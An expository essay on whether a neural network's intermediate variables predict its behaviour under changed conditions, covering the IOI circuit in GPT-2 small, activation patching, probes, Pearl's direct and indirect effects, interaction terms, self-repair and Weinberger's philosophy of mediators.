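# Whether a neural network's intermediate variables predict its behaviour when conditions change

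## Intermediate variables and the question about them

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations. The numbers these calculations produce are called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to find out which activations carry the influence of the input to the output, and what each one contributes. Their experiments usually cover a narrow set of inputs, often sentences built from a handful of templates. This leaves open whether the findings help predict how the network will behave under other conditions. Philosophers of science have asked the same question about causes in general, using drugs and household appliances as examples.

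Much of the research on networks uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-Inhibition heads pass this on to the Name Mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" towards the output. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a set of components that carries out a task.

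If the sentence is translated into Chinese or reworded, will the model still succeed, and do the Name Mover heads help anyone predict whether it will?

For one rewording, the circuit did suggest how the model would behave. The heads work by detecting a repeated name, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added sentence alone doesn't explain the errors. The success is modest, because Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, and the S-Inhibition heads also responded to the second "Mary", which their analysis had not covered.

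Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also varied the object that changes hands. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the sentences when the object was "the keys", against 7.5% for the seven other objects. This was surprising because none of the steps in the circuit concerns the object. But Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the model's first word to be exactly the right name, so a continuation like "the clerk" would also count as a failure. Wang and colleagues only compared the two names with each other. A circuit that explains the choice between "Mary" and "John" may not explain whether the model writes a name at all.

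### A trained network as a causal system

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the whole computation in three short equations:

$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f_\theta^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad y = a^{(L)}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $a^{(l)}$ the activations of layer $l$, and $y$ the output of the last layer, $L$. The weights, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and it outputs a score for every possible next word or piece of a word.

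These equations are causal claims because they give the value a layer would have had if the layer before it had been different. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that sets its value from the others. Input variables depend on no other variable, and no other variable depends on the output variables. A mediator, or intermediate variable, carries some or all of the input's influence on the output. It may be a single activation, the output of a whole attention head, or a pattern spread over many activations. Experiments are needed to determine whether an activation carries any influence from a given input to a given output.

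As Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. In that sense they already know all the low-level causal facts, but they lack a description short enough to understand and reason with.

Running the network on a new sentence is easy, and for a single sentence it is a better method than relying on such a description. But Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, note that a language task has far too many possible inputs to test, and that the inputs a model receives in use may differ from those its developers tried. Running the network also doesn't show whether its answer is right.

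### Intervention and patching

Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. In *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation* (2017), the philosopher Naftali Weinberger asks whether closing a refrigerator door turns off the light by pressing a button. The test is to leave the door open and press the button by hand. If the light goes out, the door acts on the light through the button. The test works because closing the door would also have put the button in the "pressed" state. If the button had a third position that closing the door never produced, putting it there would not show what happens when the door closes normally.

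Activation patching applies the same idea to a network. The experimenter sets an activation to the value it took on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the procedure, which for an IOI sentence goes like this:

1. Choose two sentences that differ in one respect. The first has Alice and John going to the store, the second Mary and John. In both, John gives the drink.
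2. Run the model on the Alice sentence and record its activations.
3. Run the model on the Mary sentence, but overwrite one activation, say the output of a Name Mover head at the last word, with the value recorded in step 2. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Compare the scores for "Alice" and "Mary" with those of an ordinary run on the Mary sentence.
5. Repeat for other heads, layers and positions in the text.

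If the scores shift towards "Alice", the head's output carries information about which name to write, and the rest of the model responds to it. The shift is usually partial, because other heads still carry "Mary".

Patching can only reveal components that respond to a difference between the two sentences. Exchanging one name for another shows where the model represents the names. Replacing the giver with a third person, so that no name occurs twice, shows which components respond to the repetition.

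More important for prediction, Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results don't establish how a model behaves on sentences outside the experiment. Joshi and colleagues make the same point with refusals. If changing certain activations makes a model refuse a harmful request, that is evidence that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not show that the effect will persist against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals). A patching result therefore needs further argument or experiment before it can support a forecast.

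### Readable and used information

An easier way to study a network's activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from them. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this does not make the activation a mediator. The information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. The probe may also have picked up a correlate, such as how common a word is, instead of the intended property, such as its part of speech.

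Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both mismatches in one image model trained to count black shapes on a grid. In its last layers, a probe could read the total count from the activations at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but patching the activation of one shape from a two-shape image into the same shape in a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two. The patterns held in 20 pairs of images. These results from a single small network on an artificial task show that a variable can be decodable without being causal, and the reverse, but not how often either happens.

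The separation is less sharp in a language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features from this overlap flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers selected features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the overlap and 8.5% for the probe-only features.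 The probe-only features therefore still affected the model's answers, but less than the overlapping ones did.

A variable that accompanies an outcome without causing it can predict that outcome very well, but only while the two keep occurring together. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a feature in GPT-2 small that was active almost only on sentences containing "the keys" and was by itself a good predictor of failure. Removing it did not improve accuracy on those sentences, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature appears to track the word but not to cause the failures, at least not alone and not at that layer. It is also inactive on the other 255 sentences, so it cannot be used to predict the 19 failures among them.

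A researcher can also wrongly conclude that a network doesn't use an activation because removing it changes little. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover heads at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

### Four ways in which conditions can change

Conditions can change in several ways, and a finding may hold under one change but fail under another. Here, *context* means everything that can differ between two uses of a network except the input variable whose effect is being studied.

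**A changed input.** Huang and colleagues treat a task as a function of certain input variables, which alone determine the right answer. In IOI, these variables are the names and their roles. Giving the people names from another language changes the variables' values, though the context can stay the same. The question is then whether a dependence found for some values also holds for others.

**A changed background.** Everything else in the prompt is background, including the keys and the remark about Mary's good day. Huang and colleagues also used a task that asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The correct answer stayed the same, but the model made more mistakes. Their experiments are the main evidence on both inputs and backgrounds, because they test whether variables identified under familiar conditions predict which answers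 will be correct under unfamiliar ones.

Translating a whole sentence changes the input and the background together. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Same But Different* with the multilingual model BLOOM-560M. The model preferred the right name in 100% of the English sentences and 95% of the Chinese ones, and nearly the same heads did the same jobs in both languages. This is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues identified the Chinese circuit by examining the model on Chinese, and did not forecast the 95% from the English circuit. The overlap also does not hold equally for all grammar. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared subject-verb agreement across 29 languages and found only partial sharing, which was greater among languages that mark agreement visibly on the verb.

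**A changed internal state.** Here the text stays the same and some other activation changes. For example, would patching a Name Mover head still shift the scores by the same amount if an S-Inhibition head earlier in the network had a different output? Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that patching one place at a time generally cannot answer this. They changed both heads in GPT-2 small and found that, in the median run, the Name Mover's effect moved by only 2.62% of its typical size. They call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads remains unresolved. Steering, which adds something to the activations to push a model's behaviour one way, also changes the internal state. Patching and steering both raise the worry that the network ends up in a state that no ordinary input would produce.

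**Changed weights.** Unlike the other changes, editing or further training alters $\theta$, and with it the rules that connect one layer to the next, so a mediator found beforehand may no longer play the same role. Barez and colleagues describe how further training can introduce new features and circuits or change how a network uses existing ones. More encouragingly, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and a separately trained Chinese model of the same design arrived at largely similar IOI circuits. This shows that two training runs can converge, but not what a particular edit will do to a particular network. Testing that directly requires measuring the network before and after editing or retraining.

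### The claim about mediators

Weinberger's article concerns causal systems in general and does not discuss neural networks. He claims that if one thing causes another, studying a variable causally between them helps predict whether the first would still cause the second in different circumstances. If we apply this to IOI, the cause is the arrangement of names in the sentence, the effect is the next word, and the output of the Name Mover heads is an intermediate variable.

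An earlier version of this idea comes from Stuart Glennan, one of the philosophers who revived the study of mechanisms in the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that he later defined a mechanism as consisting of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. In 2012 Glennan wrote that understanding these parts lets one determine the range of circumstances in which a dependence between two variables would hold, "roughly those circumstances in which the mechanism will not break down". Weinberger quotes the remark and calls the idea intuitive, but adds that there had been little systematic work on how studying mechanisms helps to extend a causal relationship from one context to another. His own proposal relies on separating the influence that passes through the mediator from the influence that goes round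 it, and needs no special notion of a mechanism or its parts.

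## Measuring how much of an effect passes through a variable

An example by the philosopher Germund Hesslow shows why Weinberger's proposal cannot rely on the whole effect of a cause. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) by producing a chemical in the blood, but they also lower it because they prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. Weinberger notes in *Path-Specific Effects* that the two influences might cancel, leaving pills and thrombosis uncorrelated. Anyone who knew only the whole effect would then wrongly expect the pills to be harmless for women who could not become pregnant anyway.

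### Total, direct and indirect effects

The definitions that researchers in interpretability use come from Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Let $X$ be the cause, $M$ the mediator and $Y$ the outcome, and suppose that $X$ changes from an old value $x^*$ to a new value $x$. Write $M(x)$ for the value that the mediator takes when $X$ is $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ for the outcome when someone sets $X$ to $x$ and $M$ to $m$. If only $X$ is set, $M$ follows as usual, so $Y(x)$ is the same as $Y(x, M(x))$. The three effects are:

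$$\text{total} = Y(x) - Y(x^*)$$
$$\text{natural direct} = Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*)$$
$$\text{natural indirect} = Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*)$$

The total effect is the change in the outcome when $X$ changes. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when $X$ changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when $X$ keeps its old value but the mediator takes the value that the change in $X$ would have given it. In a network, we can measure the indirect effect by patching an activation from a run on the new input into a run on the old one. For a population of patients or a collection of sentences, Pearl averages each effect over the individual cases.

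Holding the mediator at a convenient fixed value can measure a different effect from holding it at the value it would naturally have taken. Pearl's example is a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. Suppose the manufacturer finds a way to remove the headaches and wants to know whether the drug will still be effective. Patients would then take as much aspirin as they take without the drug. That amount differs from person to person, so a trial that gave everyone the same dose of aspirin would not reproduce those conditions.

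The two answers can differ greatly. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only for the headache the drug causes, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because without the headache the patient takes no aspirin and the drug does nothing. But the drug does work if the patient is given a fixed dose of aspirin. Pearl calls the effect at a fixed dose the controlled direct effect, and it is the right one for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin alongside the drug.

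The indirect effect can't be isolated by fixing the amount of aspirin, because no amount switches off the drug's own action. This is why Pearl had written a year earlier that indirect effects had no operational meaning. His solution was to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if given the drug.

### A worked example with interaction

It would be convenient if the direct and indirect effects always added up to the total, but they often don't. Take a system with two rules:

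$$M = 2X, \qquad Y = X + M + XM$$

Let $X$ go from 0 to 1. There are two ordinary runs and two mixed ones:

| Run | $X$ | $M$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old value of $X$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New value of $X$ | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| New $X$, old $M$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Old $X$, new $M$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The total effect is 5, but the direct effect of 1 and the indirect effect of 2 add up to only 3. The remaining 2 comes from the term $XM$, which is zero in both mixed runs because $X$ and $M$ are never both above zero in either. This term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of the other.

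Under the same rules, the controlled direct effect depends on the value at which $M$ is fixed. If $M$ stays at $m$ while $X$ goes from 0 to 1, $Y$ rises by $1 + m$. An experimenter could get an effect of 1, 3 or 101 by choosing 0, 2 or 100 for $m$, although this system never sets $M$ to 100 when $X$ is 0 or 1.

Pearl proved that an exact decomposition exists if one of the two effects runs backwards, from the new value of $X$ to the old one:

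$$\text{total}(x^* \to x) = \text{direct}(x^* \to x) - \text{indirect}(x \to x^*)$$

The backward indirect effect is the change in $Y$ when $X$ stays at 1 and $M$ returns from 2 to 0. $Y$ falls from 5 to 1, so the effect is $-4$. Subtracting it from the forward direct effect of 1 gives the total effect, $1 - (-4) = 5$. Subtracting the backward direct effect, $2 - 5 = -3$, from the forward indirect effect of 2 gives the same total, $2 - (-3) = 5$. In a linear system, such as $Y = X + M$, each backward effect is the forward effect with its sign reversed, so the total effect is the sum of the forward direct and indirect effects.

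Two fifths of the effect passes through $M$ if $M$ moves while $X$ is still 0, and four fifths if $M$ moves while $X$ is 1. Both figures are correct, but neither alone would predict the effect at other values of $X$. At $X = 3$, the same movement of $M$ from 0 to 2 would change $Y$ by 8. A measured indirect effect holds for the conditions under which it was measured, and the size of the interaction between $X$ and $M$ indicates how far the effect may shift when those conditions change.

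### Computing the mixed runs

In medicine, doctors can rarely observe the mixed runs directly, because $Y(x, M(x^*))$ combines two values of the same treatment. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call such quantities "cross-world". To observe one, a doctor would have to leave a patient untreated, record how much aspirin the patient takes, and then treat the same patient as if the first period had never happened, with the aspirin held at the recorded amount. This is possible only if the patient can validly go through both conditions in turn.

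Pearl gave conditions under which data from separate groups can replace the impossible experiment. Robins and colleagues object that one of these conditions cannot be tested, and describe a case where it fails. Some villagers join a trial that randomly assigns a drug for river blindness and gives them access to a clinic that can treat a harmful immune reaction to the drug. Other villagers decide for themselves whether to buy the drug, and have no clinic. Suppose we want to know how much the clinic would help if people took the drug as they do when left to choose. People who like to take medicine would buy the drug more often and accept more treatment at the clinic. Pearl's formula leaves out this link and gives a wrong answer. Yet an experiment that randomised both the drug and membership of the trial would not detect the problem, because the link is between a person's choice in one condition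 and their outcome in the other.

Their alternative is to divide the treatment into parts. Researchers could ask how smokers would fare with nicotine-free cigarettes, and one day test this in a trial, instead of asking how smokers would fare if smoking left their blood pressure unchanged.

For a neural network, the cross-world quantities can be computed directly. A researcher can run the network on the old input, record $M$, and then run it on the new input with $M$ set to the recorded value, because the first run does not affect the second. However, a mixed run may put the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce.

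### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) were the first to apply this method to language models on a large scale, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave GPT-2 models of several sizes the start of a sentence, such as "The nurse said that", and divided the probability of "he" coming next by the probability of "she". In this example the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6.

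Vig and colleagues measured the direct effect of a neuron (a single activation) by changing "nurse" to "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value. They measured the indirect effect by keeping "nurse" and giving the neuron its "man" value. They used 2,873 sentences, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training.

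To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming" before and after changing "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all 144, and six of the first heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. Changing about 4% of the neurons was likewise enough to match the effect of changing all of them. Many of the remaining heads and neurons reduced the effect when added to the set being changed. A small set can therefore match the total even though the other heads or neurons have effects, because those effects partly cancel each other.

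The heads behaved almost additively. The sum of their separate indirect effects differed from the effect of changing them all together by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model, and the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. Vig and colleagues found this surprising in a non-linear system. They proved that the direct and indirect effects must add up to the total if moving the mediator changes the outcome equally under both versions of the sentence, a condition the term $XM$ violated above. When they compared the changes under the two versions across all heads and sentences, the fitted line had a slope of 1.04, close to the ideal of 1, with considerable scatter ($R^2 = 0.78$).

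The neurons' effects were not additive. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects summed to 4.0, but changing the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce each other. Some of the gap may come from the use of ratios. If two neurons each double the ratio of "he" to "she", and together quadruple it, their separate effects are 1 and 1 but their joint effect is 3. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would add. The amount of interaction depends on the outcome measure as well as on the network.

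### Several mediators at once

Interaction also arises between mediators, and then even a strong effect can be invisible. Suppose that $M_1$ and $M_2$ both copy $X$, and that $Y$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

$$M_1 = X, \qquad M_2 = X, \qquad Y = M_1 \text{ OR } M_2$$

When $X = 1$, removing $M_1$ by setting it to 0 leaves $Y$ at 1, because $M_2$ is still 1. The same happens if we remove only $M_2$, so by this test neither variable matters. When $X = 0$, restoring $M_1$ to 1 raises $Y$ from 0 to 1, which is the whole effect, and restoring only $M_2$ does the same. The total effect is 1, but the removal scores add up to 0 and the restoration scores add up to 2.

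If $Y$ requires both mediators (AND instead of OR), removing either one eliminates the effect, and restoring only one recovers none of it.

Both tests are common in work on networks. Researchers call removal "noising", because it puts an activation from a corrupted input into a run on the original, or clean, input. Restoration is "denoising", which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two do not estimate the same quantity. With $x$ as the clean input and $x^*$ as the corrupted one:

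$$\text{denoising} = Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*)$$
$$\text{noising} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x^*)) = \text{denoising} + \text{INT}$$
$$\text{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x, M(x^*)) + Y(x^*)$$

INT is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. In the example with $M = 2X$, denoising gives 2, noising gives 4, and INT is $5 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 2$. In the OR example, INT for either mediator is $-1$. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the denoising score, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that calls the noising score the natural indirect effect and Pearl's quantity the pure indirect effect.

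### Where interaction comes from in a language model

Every component of a model like GPT-2 has a path around it. Each attention head adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. Patching one head changes its contribution to the total and leaves the rest unchanged.

Call the head's contribution $h$ on the clean input and $h'$ on the corrupted one, and the rest of the total $r$ and $r'$. If $\Psi$ stands for everything the later layers do with the total, the four runs produce $\Psi(r+h)$, $\Psi(r'+h)$, $\Psi(r+h')$ and $\Psi(r'+h')$. When $\Psi$ is a straight line, these cancel in the formula for INT and leave zero. When $\Psi$ is curved they usually don't. For example, if $r$ and $h$ are single numbers and $\Psi$ squares its input, INT is $2(r - r')(h - h')$. For the general case, Vaidyanathan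 and colleagues prove that

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|h - h'\| \cdot \|r - r'\| \cdot \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

The last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore small if either the head or the rest barely differs between the two inputs, or if the later layers respond almost linearly.

How closely noising and denoising agree depends on the choice of sentences. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by each method and correlated the two rankings. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the two sentences differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it contained three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15. On the gender-bias task of Vig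 and colleagues it was 0.603, so there too the two methods would not select quite the same heads.

Artificial test models can hide the problem. Tracr, a tool that converts short hand-written programs into the weights of a small transformer, stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. INT was almost zero everywhere in 99 of 129 such models, so a method that works on these models may still fail on a trained network.

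### Hidden interactions in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues is a good place to check what these interactions mean, because its discoverers removed heads in groups as well as singly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each consisting of an ordinary IOI sentence and a corrupted one with three other names. The outcome was the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. These are the averages for five heads, labelled by layer and number:

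| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.481 | +0.113 | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Relying on noising or denoising alone would have produced a different circuit. The Name Mover head L9H9 ranks first of all 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising, because restoring it in a corrupted run helps a great deal while removing it from a clean run does little harm. L5H5, which helps detect that a name has occurred before, shows the reverse pattern. Restoring its output has almost no effect in a sentence with no repeated name, but the model needs it in a normal IOI sentence. Noising moves the four backup heads most similar to Name Movers from ranks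 4–12 down to ranks 15–128, and denoising would drop nearly all the heads that detect the repetition.

These figures are compatible with the small interaction that Kadu and colleagues measured between one Name Mover head and one S-Inhibition head, because INT covers a head's interaction with all the rest of the model.

Scores for single heads also fail to predict what happens when several are missing. For two heads $A$ and $B$, the effect of removing both is the sum of their noising scores plus an interaction term. With more heads, there is one such term for every group of two or more, which gives about 67 million terms for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

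Removing the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the score difference by 4.75, and removing the 118 others lowered it by 1.44. Removing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, which is less than removing the 26 alone. The heads outside the circuit therefore help while the circuit is present, but push the model towards the wrong name when it is gone. This happened in 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it is not just a product of averaging.

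Switching from noising to denoising only replaces one set of omissions with another, and testing every group is impossible in a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead propose measuring INT, which needs only the four runs, and reporting it as a diagnostic. If a head has a large INT, its importance depends on the rest of the network, so its score is less trustworthy under other conditions.

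Reading a head's role from INT is harder. L5H5 and the harmful L10H7 both have a positive INT, and telling the two cases apart took further experiments on pairs of heads. The roles were also known in advance here, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that other circuits may not divide as clearly. Even within this narrow task, the standard deviation of the denoising score across sentence pairs exceeded the size of its average for 22 of the 26 heads. With 1,000 pairs, the average is precise, but it poorly predicts the score for any single pair.

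### Self-repair

In the OR example, both copies of $X$ are always active. A network can also contain a component that changes its output when another one fails, which researchers call self-repair. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are an example. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, removing the backup head L10H2 lowers the score difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the Name Movers are removed. But for three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers, including L10H10 in the table, removing the head has about the same effect in either case. A negative INT therefore did not reveal which heads compensate.

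McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct and total effects on the score of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is what the layer contributes to the score with all other layers held fixed. The total effect also includes what later layers do in response.

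For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. After one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late layers that normally lower the preferred answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

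Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still learned to compensate, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the difference between the change in the output score and the change in the component's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score of the right word, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

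One study removed single heads from several families of models, on text like that used in training, and found self-repair in many later layers. The repair was incomplete and irregular. A model might compensate fully for the loss of a head at one word and hardly at all at the next, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before the removal. An average rate of repair would therefore be of little use for predicting a particular case.

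Part of the repair happens without a backup component. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and end up larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of the repair of direct effects.

Compensation may also be a by-product of what layers do in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution, and that the reversal grows and shrinks with that contribution. If an experimenter removes the contribution, the reversal should shrink too, so the removal would do less damage than expected. However, this cannot explain the backup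 heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in the GPT-2 family.

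## Why a mediator might show whether a dependence will last

Mediators may help with prediction even though removing an attention head can do little damage on one sentence and a lot on the next. Weinberger's reason is that a new context often changes only part of the route from cause to effect, so someone who has studied the parts separately can work out what the change will do.

His doctoral dissertation, *Causal Inference Across Populations* (2015), uses the example of released prisoners, who reoffend less if they have a job. Suppose (implausibly, as he admits) that jobs have this effect only by providing income. A job scheme should then reduce reoffending less in a town where such jobs pay badly. Researchers can predict this without running the scheme there, because wages are easy to look up.

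With $X$ for the cause, $M$ for the mediator and $Y$ for the outcome, the argument of the dissertation and the 2017 article goes like this:

1. $X$ affects $Y$ at least partly through $M$.
2. We can study how $M$ responds to $X$ separately from how $Y$ responds to $X$ and $M$.
3. A new context may alter one of these responses and leave the other as it was.
4. So if we know both responses, and how the new context alters them, we can work out whether $Y$ would still depend on $X$ there.

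Step 2 relies on what the philosopher James Woodward calls modularity. In *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002), he counts something as a mechanism only if one could in principle change the behaviour of one part independently of the others. A trained network seems to meet this condition easily. Unless somebody edits the weights, each layer follows the same rule on every prompt, and only the numbers going into it change. But a researcher who studies one head usually ignores most of the other activations. These also change with the prompt, so the same value of $M$ may lead to a different output.

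The prisoner example has the same difficulty. Jobs also leave people with less free time, and the two effects may interact. As Weinberger points out, extra cash might reduce offending among people who are busy at work but increase drug use among people with free time. There may be many other paths nobody has thought of. Pearl's definitions help because the direct effect covers everything that bypasses $M$, whether or not anyone has identified it.

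### A direct effect that survives changes in the mediator

Take the earlier example again, but replace $M = 2X$ with $M = cX$, and let the rest of the prompt determine $c$:

$$M = cX, \qquad Y = X + M + XM$$

When $X$ goes from 0 to 1, $M$ goes from 0 to $c$ and $Y$ goes from 0 to $1 + 2c$. The effects in three contexts are:

| $c$ | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
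| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Someone who had measured only the total effect at $c = 2$ would have no reason to expect the effect to vanish at $c = -0.5$ and reverse below that. If they also knew the rule for $Y$, they could work out the effect from the value of $c$.

The direct effect is 1 in every row. Weinberger states the general result behind this in his 2017 article, and the dissertation explains it. Write $g$ for the rule that determines $Y$, and $m^*$ for the mediator's default value, which is the value it takes when $X$ has its old value $x^*$. Then

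$$\text{direct} = g(x, m^*) - g(x^*, m^*)$$

This formula does not include the mediator's response to the new value of $X$, so the direct effect is the same in all contexts that share $g$ and $m^*$, however $M$ responds to $X$. Weinberger had to add a symbol to causal diagrams to represent this condition, because the diagrams then in use could show that populations differed in $M$ but not that they shared its default value.

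His illustration is a student who meets a professor before writing a paper. The meeting raises the grade both because it improves the paper and because the professor marks more charitably when she knows who wrote it. The direct effect is what the meeting would add to the grade if the paper were only as good as it would have been without the meeting. This effect doesn't depend on how closely a group of students follows the professor's advice. But it may depend on how well they write without her help, because her charity may raise a good paper's grade more than a bad one's.

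The algebra shows where the default value comes in. Weinberger uses a model of this form (leaving out constants and random errors that don't affect the result):

$$M = b + \beta X, \qquad Y = \alpha X + \gamma M + \delta XM$$

For a change in $X$ from 0 to 1, the effects are:

$$\text{direct} = \alpha + b\delta, \qquad \text{indirect} = \beta\gamma, \qquad \text{total} = \alpha + b\delta + \beta\delta + \beta\gamma$$

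The direct effect depends on the mediator's default value $b$ but not on its response $\beta$. In the table, $b$ was 0. Suppose a new prompt gives $M = 3 + 2X$. The mediator still rises by 2, but it starts from 3. If we hold it at 3 and change $X$ from 0 to 1, $Y$ goes from 3 to 7, so the direct effect is 4 instead of 1. The total effect rises from 5 to 8.

The indirect effect remains 2, but only because each unit of $M$ adds the same amount to $Y$ while $X$ is 0. Weinberger warns that in other cases the amount may vary. For example, a small improvement to a very poor paper may raise the grade more than the same improvement to a good one.

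We can sometimes easily judge whether two contexts share a default value. For example, people without flu have a body temperature of around 98.6°F in most places, even if flu raises it more in one population than in another. In a network, we can measure the default by running the old input in the new context and recording $M$.

It is harder to know whether the rule for $Y$ is the same. Suppose the rule is really $Y = kX + M + XM$, and the rest of the prompt determines $k$ as well as $c$. With a default of 0, the direct effect is $k$, and we can't find it by measuring $M$. The whole dependence can also change while the direct effect stays the same. In the second row of the table, $X$ has no overall effect on $Y$, although its direct effect is still 1.

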